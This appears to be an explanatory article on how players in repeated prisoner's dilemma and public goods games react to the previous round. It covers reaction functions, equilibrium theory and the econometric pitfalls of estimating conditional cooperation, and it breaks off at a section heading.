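# How players react to recent history in repeated games: reaction functions and conditional cooperation

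## What a reaction function is and why dependence on the last round needs explaining

In a repeated game, the same players face the same decision again and again. The game they play in each round is called the stage game, and a complete run of rounds with the same partner or group is called a match. Since the 1970s, experimental economists have studied repeated games in the laboratory, where they pay people according to their choices and record every round.

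In these records, what a player does now depends strongly on what happened in the last round or two. Players tend to cooperate when their partner has just cooperated and to hold back when their partner has just held back. A reaction function is a rule or estimated equation that gives a player's current choice based on what happened in earlier rounds. Such functions usually show conditional cooperation, meaning that people cooperate more when others have cooperated more or when they expect others to.

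The pattern is familiar from daily life, but it still needs explaining because standard theory predicts no reaction in some of the games where people react, and in the rest it allows so many different reactions that it doesn't predict any particular one.

### The two games

Much of the evidence comes from the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or to defect. Payoffs differ across experiments, so *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016), a survey that pools 157,170 choices by 2,415 people, puts them on one scale. It subtracts the payoff for mutual defection from every payoff, then divides by the difference between the payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Mutual defection is then always worth 0 and mutual cooperation 1, so only the other two payoffs can vary.

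| Own choice | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperate | 1 | −l |
| Defect | 1 + g | 0 |

Here g is the extra gain from defecting on a cooperator, and l is the loss from cooperating with a defector. Both are positive, so a player earns more in the current round by defecting whatever the partner does. Experimenters usually also keep g − l below 1, so that two players cannot beat mutual cooperation by taking turns exploiting each other. *Problem Set 6* from an MIT game theory course (Ball, 2025) uses payoffs of 2 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, 3 for the lone defector and −1 for the lone cooperator. On the common scale these become 1, 0, 1.5 and −0.5, so g and l are both 0.5. The rescaling would mislead if people cared about the raw size of the payoffs, but Dal Bó and Fréchette found that raw size had no significant effect on first-round cooperation.

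The linear public goods game offers a finer choice to a larger group. In the version that Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, gave to 140 students, four players each receive 20 tokens and decide how many to put into a common project. A player who contributes x₁ while the others contribute x₂, x₃ and x₄ earns

20 − x₁ + 0.4 (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄).

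The 0.4 is the marginal per capita return, the amount each group member earns from one token given to the public good. A player who contributes a token gives up 1 and gets back 0.4, a net loss of 0.6, but the group as a whole earns 1.6. Each player earns 20 if all four keep everything and 32 if all four contribute everything. A free rider among three full contributors earns 44, while they earn 24 each. Selfish players should therefore contribute nothing, whatever they think the others will do.

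### Two ways to write a reaction function

Let x(t) be a player's choice in round t and y(t) the partner's. The simplest reaction function is a straight line:

x(t+1) = k + a·x(t) + b·y(t).

The own-lag coefficient, a, measures how much the player's own last choice carries over into the next one. The other-lag coefficient, b, measures the response to the partner's last choice. The constant k is what the player would choose after a round in which both chose zero. In a group of four, y is the average choice of the other three.

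Berg, Chen and Kantarcioglu (2013), in *The dynamics of costly information sharing, falsification and accuracy*, estimated such a line. They paired people for 16 rounds and let each decide how many of two database entries to pass to the partner, at a cost of one dollar per entry. In the treatment where both players won a bonus if either reconstructed the full database, they found a = 0.523 and b = 0.258, in a regression that also took account of false entries and of success in the previous round. One more entry from the partner thus went with about a quarter of an entry more in return. (Lasting differences between generous and stingy people can inflate estimates of a.)

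When the choice is simply to cooperate or defect, researchers more often write the reaction as four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of the previous round. With the player's own choice written first, these outcomes are cc, cd, dc and dd. A rule of this kind is a memory-one strategy. Three famous ones contain only zeros and ones:

| Strategy | after cc | after cd | after dc | after dd |
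| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always Defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Grim | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Tit-for-tat copies the partner's last choice. Grim cooperates until either player defects, and then defects for good. Both cooperate in the first round. The four probabilities describe only reactions to a previous round, so they do not determine this first choice.

Tit-for-tat also belongs to a narrower class, the reactive strategies, which depend only on the partner's last move. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* (2016) also calls them memory-1/2 strategies.

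If cooperation counts as 1 and defection as 0, the line gives the four probabilities as k after dd, k + a after cd, k + b after dc, and k + a + b after cc. Tit-for-tat fits exactly, with k = 0, a = 0 and b = 1. Grim doesn't fit for any values, because the line adds the same b for the partner's cooperation whether or not the player cooperated too. For Grim, the partner's cooperation raises the probability from 0 to 1 if the player also cooperated, and leaves it at 0 otherwise. For the same reason, detecting moody conditional cooperation, in which the response to others' cooperation depends on whether the player cooperated in the previous round, requires the four separate probabilities.

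### What the slopes imply for the course of play

If both players follow the same line and a + b is below 1, their choices settle at k / (1 − a − b). With a = 0.5, b = 0.25 and k = 2.5 tokens, they settle at 10 tokens.

Now let something push the players off it, and call their deviations from the settled level u and v. One round later the deviations are au + bv and av + bu. Adding the two gives (a + b)(u + v), and subtracting them gives (a − b)(u − v). The pair's average deviation therefore shrinks by the factor a + b each round, and the gap between the players by the factor a − b. In the example the factors are 0.75 and 0.25. Here is what follows if one player drops by 4 tokens for a single round:

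| Rounds since the drop | First player | Partner | Average | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −4 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| 1 | −2 | −1 | −1.5 | −1 |
| 2 | −1.25 | −1 | −1.125 | −0.25 |
| 3 | −0.875 | −0.8125 | −0.844 | −0.0625 |

The players' contributions quickly converge, then recover slowly together. Over a long match the lapse removes 16 tokens of contributions, a third of them the partner's. If the players ignored each other (b = 0, with a still 0.5), the same lapse would remove only 8, all from the player who lapsed, so even a modest response to the partner doubles the loss. The arithmetic is similar in a group of four who react to the average of the other three. Each round, the group's average shortfall is still multiplied by a + b, and the gap between any two members by a − b/3.

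Tit-for-tat is the extreme case. Its factors are 1 and −1, so the disturbance never fades but alternates between the two players, going from (−4, 0) to (0, −4) and back to (−4, 0).

In the example, adding one token to the constant k raises the settled level by 4 tokens and leaves both slopes unchanged. So a group that cooperates more may react to recent history exactly as other groups do. A group that starts above its settled level will drift down towards it without anyone changing their rule. Fischbacher and Gächter saw contributions fall over ten rounds in all six of their sessions. A linear reaction function can produce this kind of decline, but other things can too.

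### What theory predicts when everyone knows the last round

The usual benchmark is a player who is rational, cares only about their own earnings, and assumes the others are the same. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. It is subgame perfect if this holds after every possible history, including histories that the strategies would never produce.

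If both players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma know which round is the last, they both defect in it regardless of what went before, because nothing follows it. Their choices in the next-to-last round therefore can't affect what happens in the last, so they defect there too. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Repeated Games* illustrates this step with a stage game that pays 5 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, 6 to a lone defector and 0 to a lone cooperator. Each player is sure to get 1 in the last round, so the totals at stake in the round before it are 6, 2, 7 and 1 respectively. Adding 1 to every payoff doesn't change which choice is best, so both players still defect. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, back to the first. Ball gives the general result that if the stage game has exactly one Nash equilibrium, then the game repeated any fixed number of times has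 exactly one subgame perfect equilibrium. This also covers the public goods game, where the single equilibrium is to contribute nothing.

In terms of reaction functions, all four probabilities are zero, and so are both slopes. This holds even if players occasionally slip, because a player can't use a partner's slip to predict what the partner will do next and gains nothing by responding to it. Berg and colleagues likewise conclude that players in their game who followed equilibrium strategies with some random error would show zero coefficients on the partner's last choices. But their estimates of b were clearly above zero in all four treatments. In two of these, only the first player to get the database right won the bonus, so sharing nothing was the equilibrium of a single round, yet b was still 0.231 and 0.206.

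The single-equilibrium condition matters because, when a stage game has several equilibria, players can let earlier conduct decide which one they play at the end. That gives them a selfish reason to attend to history. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, cite earlier proofs that such a game can support a wide range of outcomes even over a fixed number of rounds.

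### What theory permits when the end or the partner is uncertain

In many experiments, players do not know which round will be the last. After each round, a random draw decides whether the match continues, with continuation probability δ. With δ = 0.75, a match lasts four rounds on average. The backward argument no longer applies because it requires a known last round, so a player must weigh the immediate gain from defecting against the partner's likely response in later rounds. Two players who both use Grim can sustain cooperation if δ is high enough relative to the temptation g.

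They can sustain many other outcomes too. According to the folk theorem, sufficiently patient players can achieve in equilibrium any feasible average payoffs that leave each of them better off than the worst the others could force on them. Fudenberg and Maskin proved this for subgame perfect equilibria with discounting, for two players in general and for larger groups under a mild extra condition. In their construction, the others punish a deviator for a set number of rounds, and a player who fails to punish is punished in turn. Always Defect against Always Defect is also an equilibrium for every δ. Theory is therefore compatible with strong reactions, elaborate reactions and no reaction. Dal Bó and Fréchette report the long-standing complaint that it gives no sharp predictions.

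Doubt about the partner can sustain cooperation, just as an uncertain end can. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, keep a known last round but let one player suspect, with some small probability, that the other can only play tit-for-tat. A selfish player under this suspicion has a reason to imitate tit-for-tat, because defecting on a partner who has just cooperated would reveal the selfishness, and both would then defect for the rest of the match. With g = l = 0.5 and a suspicion of one in ten, their formula guarantees this imitation whenever more than 52 rounds remain, and they note that their bounds are loose. The number of rounds in which either player defects stays below a fixed limit, however long the match.

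This explanation of why people reciprocate depends on the suspicion being that the other player plays tit-for-tat. Fudenberg and Maskin showed that other, equally small suspicions support every outcome that the open-ended game supports. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* reaches a similarly permissive result when the number of rounds is not quite common knowledge.

### Why the last round in particular

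None of this singles out the most recent round. In *Repeated games with one-memory* (2009), Barlo, Carmona and Sabourian proved that one round of memory is enough for the folk theorem when players have a rich range of actions. But their method stores the whole past in small differences between actions, as if a contribution of 10.01 tokens stood for one history and 10.02 for another. People's conditional cooperation is nothing like this. In *The Bounded Memory Folk Theorem* (2011), they add that with only a few possible actions, one round of memory may support no efficient outcome, and that longer memory restores the theorem. They also mention psychological evidence that people pay special attention to recent history, but this doesn't follow from the theorems.

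Equilibrium theory does not even particularly favor rules that react only to the partner. *A Note on Reactive Equilibria in the Discounted Prisoner's Dilemma* (Kalai, Samet and Stanford, 1988) examines when two tit-for-tat players are in a subgame perfect equilibrium. Suppose the first player has just cooperated, and compare the history where the second player also cooperated with the one where the second player defected. Tit-for-tat ignores one's own past, so the second player will respond to the first player's future moves in the same way after either history, and the most the first player can earn is therefore the same. But tit-for-tat prescribes lasting cooperation after one history and endless alternation after the other, and these pay the same only by coincidence. The full conditions are g = l = δ/(1 − δ), so at δ = 0.75 both g and l must equal 3. More generally, if one player reacts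 only to the other's moves, the only subgame perfect equilibrium that survives small changes in patience is defection by both in every round.

Reactive rules do better under the weaker standard of Nash equilibrium. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (Glynatsi, Nowak and Hilbe, 2024) studies players who respond to their partner's last n moves in a game that repeats forever, where cooperating costs one player something and gives the other a larger benefit. Suppose the cost is half the benefit and players count their partner's defections over the last five rounds. Full cooperation is then an equilibrium if a player's probability of cooperating is at most 90% after one defection, 80% after two, and so on. A defection five rounds ago counts as much as one in the last round. For players who remember two rounds and their order, the condition limits only the average response to the two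 records that mix cooperation and defection, so an equilibrium strategy may even give the older move more weight. The paper also proves that a player facing someone who remembers n rounds never needs a longer memory. If everyone else reacts only to the last round, a player gains nothing by looking further back, but the same is true when everyone else reacts to the last two rounds or the last ten.

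Equilibrium alone therefore doesn't explain why players' choices depend on the last round, and researchers have proposed three main explanations. The first is that people want to match what they expect others to give, and the last round is their most recent evidence of that. The second is that people reward cooperation and punish defection because the match will continue, and expecting these responses makes cooperation profitable. The third is that people repeat profitable choices and abandon unprofitable ones, and they seem to react to others only because their earnings depend on what others chose.

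## How reaction functions are estimated from round-by-round data

The three explanations differ on what players respond to and in which games, so comparing them requires a reliable measure of the response. But laboratory records contain only choices, and players who ignore each other can still produce a sequence of choices that looks like a reaction.

### Regression on lagged choices

The most direct method fits the straight-line reaction function to everyone's choices at once, with an added error e for everything the line leaves out. Least squares finds the constant k, the own-lag coefficient a and the other-lag coefficient b that minimize the sum of squared errors. To read b as the typical player's response, we have to assume that all players share the same coefficients, that the partner's last choice matters equally whatever the player did in that round, and that the error is unrelated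 to the earlier choices in the equation. This last assumption causes most of the problems described below.

Observations from the same pair are also not independent. Berg and colleagues had 750 observations per treatment, from 50 pairs over 15 rounds (the first of the 16 rounds is excluded because it has no previous round). They clustered their standard errors by pair, which allows errors within a pair to be correlated in any way. Clustering usually widens the margin of error, but it doesn't correct bias in the coefficient.

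To find out whether an incentive changes the reaction, a researcher needs separate coefficients for each treatment and a test of whether they differ. Seemingly unrelated regressions provide both. They are equivalent to running one regression per treatment, or to pooling the data and letting every coefficient shift with the treatment. With D equal to 1 in the second treatment and 0 in the first, the pooled version is

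x(t+1) = k + a·x(t) + b·y(t) + D·[k′ + a′·x(t) + b′·y(t)] + e(t+1).

b′ is the difference between treatments in the response to the partner, and k′ is the difference in the constant, so each can be tested against zero. Including D without its interaction terms would force the slopes to be equal and push any change in them into k′. A failure to find a difference can simply reflect imprecise estimates. Each of Berg and colleagues' 100 participants played all four treatments, with a new partner in each, so clustering by pair does not account for correlation between the same person's choices in different treatments.

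### Logit models and tables

When the choice is to cooperate or defect, a straight line can predict probabilities below 0 or above 1. A logit model prevents this by bending the line into an S-shaped curve:

P(cooperate) = 1 / (1 + exp[−(k + a·x + b·y)]).

Berg and colleagues also tried logit and similar models, got results like those of their linear models, and kept the linear ones because they are easier to interpret. The choice of model matters more when testing whether two influences interact. Suppose players cooperate 10% of the time after dd and 30% after either cd or dc. Without an interaction term, a linear model predicts 50% cooperation after cc and a logit predicts 62%. So if the true rate after cc is 62%, a linear regression shows an interaction of 12 percentage points and a logit shows none.

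A table avoids this problem by reporting how often players cooperated after each of the four outcomes. It requires no assumption about the shape of the response (a regression that includes x, y and their product reproduces it exactly). But it leaves out everything before the last round, and it averages over whichever players reached each outcome. *Individual Strategy Choice in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Backhaus and Breitmoser, 2024) compiles such tables from 12 experiments with almost 145,000 choices. It cautions that when players differ, these averages need not equal the average of the players' strategies.

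### Apparent reactions among people who don't react

Stable differences between players can look like persistence. In a hypothetical population, half the players cooperate with probability 0.9 in every round and the other half with probability 0.1, whatever has happened before. Of those who cooperated in the last round, 90% belong to the cooperative half, so 82% of them cooperate again, compared with 18% of those who defected. If their partners' choices are unrelated to their own, the own-lag coefficient is 0.64, even though no player's last choice influences the next.

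If the same players have partners who use tit-for-tat, the partner's last choice copies the player's own choice one round earlier, so it gives further evidence of which half the player belongs to. From the third round on, the players cooperate 89% of the time after cc, 11% after dd, and 50% after cd or dc. Both coefficients are 0.39, although both true reactions are still zero. The other-lag coefficient reflects the partner's reaction to the player.

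| Players observed | Their partners | after cc | after cd | after dc | after dd |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half cooperate 90% of the time, half 10% | Unrelated choices | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| The same | Tit-for-tat | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| Half tit-for-tat, half Always Defect | Each other | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second row has the shape that Backhaus and Breitmoser call semi-grim, with cooperation frequent after cc, rare after dd, and about equally likely after cd and dc. They find this shape in the averages of nearly every experiment. The example shows that the averages can't establish their finding, though it doesn't show that the finding is an artefact.

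The last row is identical to the table for Grim, although nobody in that population plays Grim. A tit-for-tat player would cooperate after dc but never reaches that history, because tit-for-tat never defects on a partner who has been cooperating. Everyone observed after dc is therefore an Always Defect player. Players' own strategies affect which histories they reach, so researchers never observe some responses. Nay and Gilligan (2016), in *Data-Driven Dynamic Decision Models*, give a similar case: once a player has defected on a Grim opponent, the opponent never cooperates again, so the data reveal little about how the player would respond to cooperation.

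### Player fixed effects in short panels

Researchers usually account for stable differences between players by giving each player a separate constant, called a fixed effect. This is equivalent to subtracting each player's average from that player's choices. It removes the differences but introduces a bias, because the average includes the choices being predicted. An unusually high contribution in round 5 raises the player's average and so lowers the adjusted figure for round 4. High choices then tend to follow low adjusted ones, which lowers the estimated own-lag coefficient.

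Nickell (1981), in *Biases in Dynamic Models with Fixed Effects*, derived expressions for this bias, which doesn't disappear as the number of players grows. The *Lab6 slides* from a University of Washington course approximate it as −(1 + a)/(T − 1) for T rounds. With a = 0.5 and T = 15, the bias is −0.11, so the estimate would be about 0.39. With T = 4, the formula gives −0.5, as large as the coefficient, though the approximation is rough for so few rounds. Using one constant per person across many matches, rather than a separate constant for every match, makes T larger and the bias smaller.

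The other-lag coefficient is also biased if the partner reacts to the player. *Back to Feedback* (Bonhomme, 2025) explains that fixed-effects estimates are biased whenever an explanatory variable responds to past outcomes. Here the explanatory variable is the partner's last choice, and the past outcomes are the player's own earlier choices.

Several corrections exist, but each has a drawback. *Half-Panel Jackknife Fixed Effects Estimation of Panels with Weakly Exogenous Regressors* (Chudik, Pesaran and Yang, 2016) develops the half-panel jackknife for variables of this kind. The method relies on the bias being about twice as large in half as many rounds. Doubling the full estimate and subtracting the average of the estimates from the two halves then cancels most of the bias, provided that people behave the same way in both halves. Arellano and Bond's method uses changes from round to round,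 which removes the constants, and predicts the most recent change from older choices, but those predictions can be weak. In *Dynamic Biases of Static Panel Data Estimators*, Klosin (2024) applied this method to data on temperature and national income, and the estimates changed sign depending on which older values she used.

Leaving out the player's own last choice can make the estimates worse. In Klosin's simulations, omitting the past outcome biased the remaining estimates by more than Nickell's bias did, even when the variable of interest was random. Reporting the own-lag coefficient both with and without fixed effects is sensible. Stable differences between players push the estimate up without fixed effects, and the short panel pushes it down with them, so the true value often lies between the two.

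### Declines that both players share

Suppose two players ignore each other, and both give 10 tokens, then 9, then 8 and so on, perhaps because both are slowly learning that giving costs them money. Each player's choice is the other's last choice minus 1. Regressing one player's choices on the other's previous choices gives a slope of exactly 1, the value for perfect tit-for-tat, with no error.

Adding the player's own last choice doesn't help, because it is identical to the partner's and no regression can separate their effects. Controlling for the round number removes the false slope but leaves nothing to estimate, since the round alone determines both players' choices. Real data contain some scatter, so the software will return a coefficient, but it depends entirely on that scatter.

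Round controls remove only a decline that is common to the whole session. If contributions fall faster in some pairs than in others for reasons other than partners reacting to each other, part of the false slope remains. The controls can also remove part of the real reaction when players start above their settled level and respond to each other as contributions fall. A useful check is to replace the partner's last choice with that of a stranger in another pair. The player never saw the stranger's choices, so any slope that remains must come from the common path.

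### Estimating the shares of different strategies

A fixed effect lets people differ in how much they cooperate but not in how they react. Finite-mixture models drop that restriction by supposing that the population consists of a few types, each with its own strategy. Let wⱼ be the share of type j and sⱼ its strategy. If player i is of type j, the probability of that player's whole series of choices c is the product of the probabilities that sⱼ gives to each choice, given the history up to that point. Nobody observes the player's type, so the model averages over the types, and the log-likelihood of the data is

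ln L = Σᵢ ln [ Σⱼ wⱼ · Πₜ Pr(cᵢₜ | sⱼ) ].

The computer searches for the shares, and any unknown probabilities within the strategies, that make this as large as possible.

The most common version is the strategy frequency estimation method. It starts from a list of strategies and assumes that in each round players follow their strategy with probability 1 − γ and slip with probability γ. If m of a player's n choices match a strategy, the series of choices has probability (1 − γ)ᵐ·γⁿ⁻ᵐ under that strategy. If γ = 0.1 and a player's ten choices match tit-for-tat nine times and Always Defect four times, the series is about 59,000 times as likely under tit-for-tat as under Always Defect. Ten rounds are plenty if the strategies prescribe different choices after the observed history. But if both players cooperate throughout, tit-for-tat, Grim and always cooperating all match every choice, so the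 method can't distinguish them.

*Position Uncertainty in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (2025) points out that slips in this method are equally likely however much they reduce a player's payoff. It describes an alternative in which people compare expected payoffs with some random error, so mistakes that lose more are rarer. *Position Uncertainty in a Sequential Public Goods Game* (2023) notes that Bardsley and Moffatt have proposed a similar mixture of predetermined types for games in which players choose an amount.

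A bigger worry is that the method can only assign players to strategies on the researcher's list. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), which applies the method to people facing an AI opponent, uses six strategies. Backhaus and Breitmoser observe that if a list contained only Always Defect and tit-for-tat, the method would assign everyone to one or the other, even if nobody played either. They therefore add strategies that cooperate with intermediate probabilities, and also let players switch strategies between matches.

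Adding a flexible strategy such as semi-grim to the list raises the opposite concern, that players who use other strategies will be assigned to it. Backhaus and Breitmoser simulated groups of 50 players who followed simple fixed rules, in proportions that Dal Bó and Fréchette had reported for 17 treatments. With 20 choices per player after the first round, their method identified the right class of strategy 93% of the time and wrongly chose semi-grim in 1.6% of runs. Romero and Rosokha had found in their own simulations that some players were misclassified as semi-grim because many of the simulated strategies were missing from the list. Backhaus and Breitmoser reply that few real players use strategies missing from theirs. Their evidence is Dal Bó and Fréchette's shares, which also come from a fixed list, so the reply is weaker than the simulation suggests.

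Nay and Gilligan's program searches all the rules that a machine with a few internal states can carry out, rather than a list of candidates, and keeps the one that best predicts people's choices. The winning two-state rule predicted 82% of choices in data it had not been fitted to, against 77% for tit-for-tat and 72% for Grim. However, a single rule for everybody does not capture the differences between people that mixtures were meant to capture.

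Researchers still disagree about which strategy types to include. In *Optimization Incentives, Learning, and Strategy Selection in Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas*, Andres, Bao and colleagues (2026) have committed in advance to comparing a mixture of Always Defect, Grim and tit-for-tat with a mixture of Always Defect and two semi-grim types. They will also fit two types with unrestricted memory-one probabilities, which should show whether both lists are too narrow.

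### Clustering players by their cooperation rates

K-means clustering groups players by their behaviour without needing a list of strategies. Heller and Tubul (2023), in *Strategies in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, describe each of 1,734 players by five cooperation rates, one for first rounds and one for rounds following each of the four outcomes. The algorithm picks some players as starting centres, assigns everyone to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. Heller and Tubul ran it 300 times from different starting points and kept the tightest grouping. To choose the number of clusters, they looked for the point beyond which adding another made little difference. That point appeared to be between four and six clusters on one measure and about four on another, and they settled on five.

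The method treats every rate as equally well measured, whether it is based on two choices or two hundred. Only 68% of the players had experienced all four outcomes. For the rest, Heller and Tubul replaced each missing rate with the player's overall cooperation rate, so someone who cooperated in 30 of 300 rounds and never experienced mutual cooperation counts as cooperating 10% of the time after cc. Data on choices after the mixed outcomes, cd and dc, are especially scarce. In the second halves of sessions, Backhaus and Breitmoser found 1,278 players with at least five choices after dd, but only 448 after cd and 431 after dc.

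Backhaus and Breitmoser use a simulation to show that clustering can find different types of people where none exist if each person is observed only a few times. They had 100 simulated people toss the same fair coin four times each, then clustered them by their share of heads. By chance, about 31 of the 100 will get at most one head and another 31 at least three. Every run produced at least three clusters, with one at 50% heads and others at about 15% and 85%. A mixture model, which accounts for the fact that each share rests on only four tosses, correctly found a single type of coin.

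Heller and Tubul's players made 84 choices each on average, so their clusters are better supported than the coin-tossers', except after cd and dc. Heller and Tubul repeated their comparisons on each half of the data and got similar results. But they assigned each player to the best-fitting cluster separately in each half, so this doesn't test whether a player's type stays the same.

Longer matches give each rate more observations. Montero-Porras, Grujić and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Strategies from Observations in Long Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Experiments*, had 188 people play 100 rounds, some with one partner throughout and some with a new partner every round. They grouped people first by how often each outcome had occurred, then by how they responded to it. This compares players with similar histories, but because players help create their own histories, the first grouping already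 sorts them partly by strategy. They also concluded that people are mostly learning the game during the first 25 rounds. This is a problem for every method that assumes a stable strategy, since many experiments use matches much shorter than 25 rounds.

### Asking players for their strategies

Researchers can also have players state their strategies. In *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games*, Gill and Rosokha (2026) use an experiment in which 394 students each played 25 matches. At the start of each match, a student picked one of ten strategies, and the computer played it against another student's strategy.

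The strategy method reveals responses to histories that never occur. *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games* (2025) studied 192 people in games where players take turns to pass or end the game. Turn-by-turn play revealed where a player planned to stop in only 63% of cases. Gill and Rosokha note that estimating strategies from round-by-round choices requires people to keep the same strategy over many matches, so it can't show what they do before they gain experience.

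Backhaus and Breitmoser object that committing to a strategy changes the incentives. Their example is a slightly risk-averse person who won't pay $4 for a ticket that has an even chance of paying $10 or nothing. The same person should accept a bundle of 20 such tickets for $80, and would pay up to $99.35, because the gains and losses largely cancel out. A player who commits to one strategy for 20 matches can likewise take more risk than someone deciding one round at a time. They also expect players who commit to favor simple rules, whose payoffs are easier to work out, and rules like tit-for-tat that do well when nobody can revise their plans.

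How much the hedging matters depends on how people think about round-by-round play. If an experiment pays the total from many rounds, people who play round by round also hold a bundle of gambles, and the incentives differ only if they judge each choice in isolation. Backhaus and Breitmoser concede that nobody can currently measure the resulting bias.

The most direct evidence they cite comes from Romero and Rosokha, whose participants first played normally and later committed to strategies for 20 matches:

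| | after cc | after cd | after dc | after dd |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Round-by-round play | 0.86 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.13 |
| Committed strategies | 0.78 | 0.17 | 0.46 | 0.14 |

Backhaus and Breitmoser call behavior surprisingly robust, given how much the incentives changed. But cooperation after cd, when the partner had defected, fell by half, and how players respond to defection is important to any account of reciprocity. Some of the drop may reflect experience, since the commitment phase came later.

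Gill and Rosokha accept that the strategies players state could differ from how they play round by round, but give several reasons not to worry much. Earlier experiments found a similar mix of strategies with both methods. A survey by Brandts and Charness, covering many kinds of games, found no treatment effect that appeared when players stated strategies but not when they played directly. A stated strategy still specifies how to respond to each history, so players must think about punishment and forgiveness. The students in Gill and Rosokha's experiment had practised round by round and watched every match unfold on the screen. With the payoffs used, full cooperation and full defection are both equilibria under either method.

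These replies are more convincing for overall patterns than for exact probabilities. The evidence that the mix of strategies is similar rests partly on a comparison with shares estimated from fixed lists, which may omit the same strategies as the menu that players chose from. Hedging should be a smaller problem in Gill and Rosokha's own experiment because each strategy applied to only one match. In the centipede games, play ended on average at almost the same point with full strategies as with direct play (3.86 in both cases), but slightly later, at 4.00, when players stated only where they would stop. How players are asked for their strategies can therefore matter as much as whether they are asked.

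### Designs that identify a causal reaction

A player's reaction is causal if changing only the partner's last choice would change what the player does next. The cleanest way to test this is to have a computer play the partner and choose its moves at random, so that they can't reflect the player's earlier choices or a decline in cooperation common to both players. The difference between the player's average choice after the computer cooperates and after it defects is then the causal reaction. Random moves also produce histories that players would rarely reach with each other.

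People may treat a programmed partner differently from a person. Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues (2024), in *Human and Algorithmic Cooperation*, found that people's cooperation depended on the kind of algorithm they faced. A player who knows that the partner's moves are random also has no reason to reward or punish those moves. Programmed partners are therefore useful for separating motives, but reactions to them are a weak guide to how strongly people react to each other.

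In the strategy method, players still have human partners, but before anyone's choice is known, each player states what they would do for every possible choice by the others. In a public goods game, this gives a schedule for each person, such as contributing 0 tokens if the others average 0, 4 if they average 10, and 8 if they average 20. The slope of 0.4 is calculated from one person's answers, so it needs no fixed effect. Players also cannot select the situations they answer for. The method assumes that people would do what they say when the situation arises. In its usual form, players respond only to the others' choices in a single round, with no history of earlier rounds.

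Researchers can also keep the game the same and randomly vary what players see. In a group of four, the computer might show each player the last contribution of one randomly chosen groupmate. Two players with identical records may then see different contributions, such as 2 tokens and 18 tokens. Over many such draws, the average difference in what they give next is the effect of what they saw. Players who know they are seeing only one groupmate's contribution will probably respond less than they would to the whole group's, so this design tends to understate the full reaction.

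Random rematching, in which players get a new partner every round, comes close to the same thing. The last partner's choice is then nearly unrelated to the player's own past choices, apart from any drift in behavior across the whole session. But rematching also removes the prospect of continuing with the same partner, which may be one reason players react to what a partner did.

All of these designs randomize what the partner does or what the player learns about it, but not the player's own last move. If people respond more strongly to a partner's cooperation after cooperating themselves, as in moody conditional cooperation, the reason may be that cooperators and defectors are different kinds of people. Random errors in carrying out choices partly solve this problem, because they sometimes reverse the player's own move as well as the partner's. Fudenberg and colleagues built such errors into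 their repeated prisoner's dilemma. However, the errors also change the game. Heller and Tubul cite evidence that players use more lenient and more complicated strategies when they can't observe each other's actions perfectly.

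## The view that people match what they expect others to give

Many people will put money into a common project if they think others are doing the same. They know that each token they give lowers their own earnings, and they aren't giving to encourage others to give in later rounds. Some may dislike unequal outcomes, some may want to return kindness, and some may want to do their part when others do theirs, for its own sake. But they usually have to choose before they can see what the others have chosen, so they rely on a forecast based largely on the last round.

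A selfish player in a public goods game does not need to predict what others will give. Andreozzi, Ploner and Saral (2020), in *The stability of conditional cooperation*, point out that people who want to reciprocate see the game as closer to a coordination problem, in which the best choice depends on what the others will do. The others' contributions in the last round therefore change what these players expect, which in turn changes what they give.

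### What people say they would give

The standard way to measure the wish to match comes from Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr's *Are people conditionally cooperative?* (2001). They used the strategy method with 44 Zurich students in a public goods game with four players and 20 tokens each. Each student first chose a single contribution, then filled in a table with how much they would give for each average contribution the other three might make, from 0 to 20 tokens.

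A die roll then selected one member of each group to contribute according to their table, and the other three gave their single contributions. If those three gave 4, 6 and 8 tokens, their average was 6. If the fourth player had entered 5 tokens for an average of 6, the group contributed 23 tokens in total. Any entry could therefore affect earnings, and a selfish player had a reason to enter 0 throughout the table. The students knew they would play only once, so nobody could use the table to build a reputation.

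Half of the students gave more when the others gave more, and about 30% wrote nothing but zeros. Fischbacher and Gächter later used the same table with their 140 students and found similar shares:

| Response to the others' average contribution | 44 students | 140 students |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rises with it (conditional cooperators) | 50% | 55% |
| Always zero (free riders) | 30% | 23% |
| Rises up to a point, then falls | 14% | 12% |
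| Other patterns | 7% | 10% |

Thöni and Volk (2018), in *Conditional cooperation*, combined 17 replications with more than 7,000 participants. Researchers had not always classified people by the same criteria, so they refined the definitions and reclassified everyone. The results largely matched the original findings. Conditional cooperation was the most common pattern and free riding was frequent, but very few people gave a fixed positive amount regardless of what others gave.

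These shares are a poor measure of how strongly people respond. Someone whose table rises from 0 to 4 tokens counts as a conditional cooperator, just like someone who matches the others exactly. Only four of the 22 conditional cooperators in the first experiment matched exactly, and only 11.9% of the group's entries were higher than the contribution they responded to. Fischbacher and colleagues call this a self-serving bias. Among the 140 students, the average table (free riders included) was close to a straight line, starting at 0.956 tokens when the others gave nothing and rising by 0.425 for each token they gave.

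### From the last round to the next contribution

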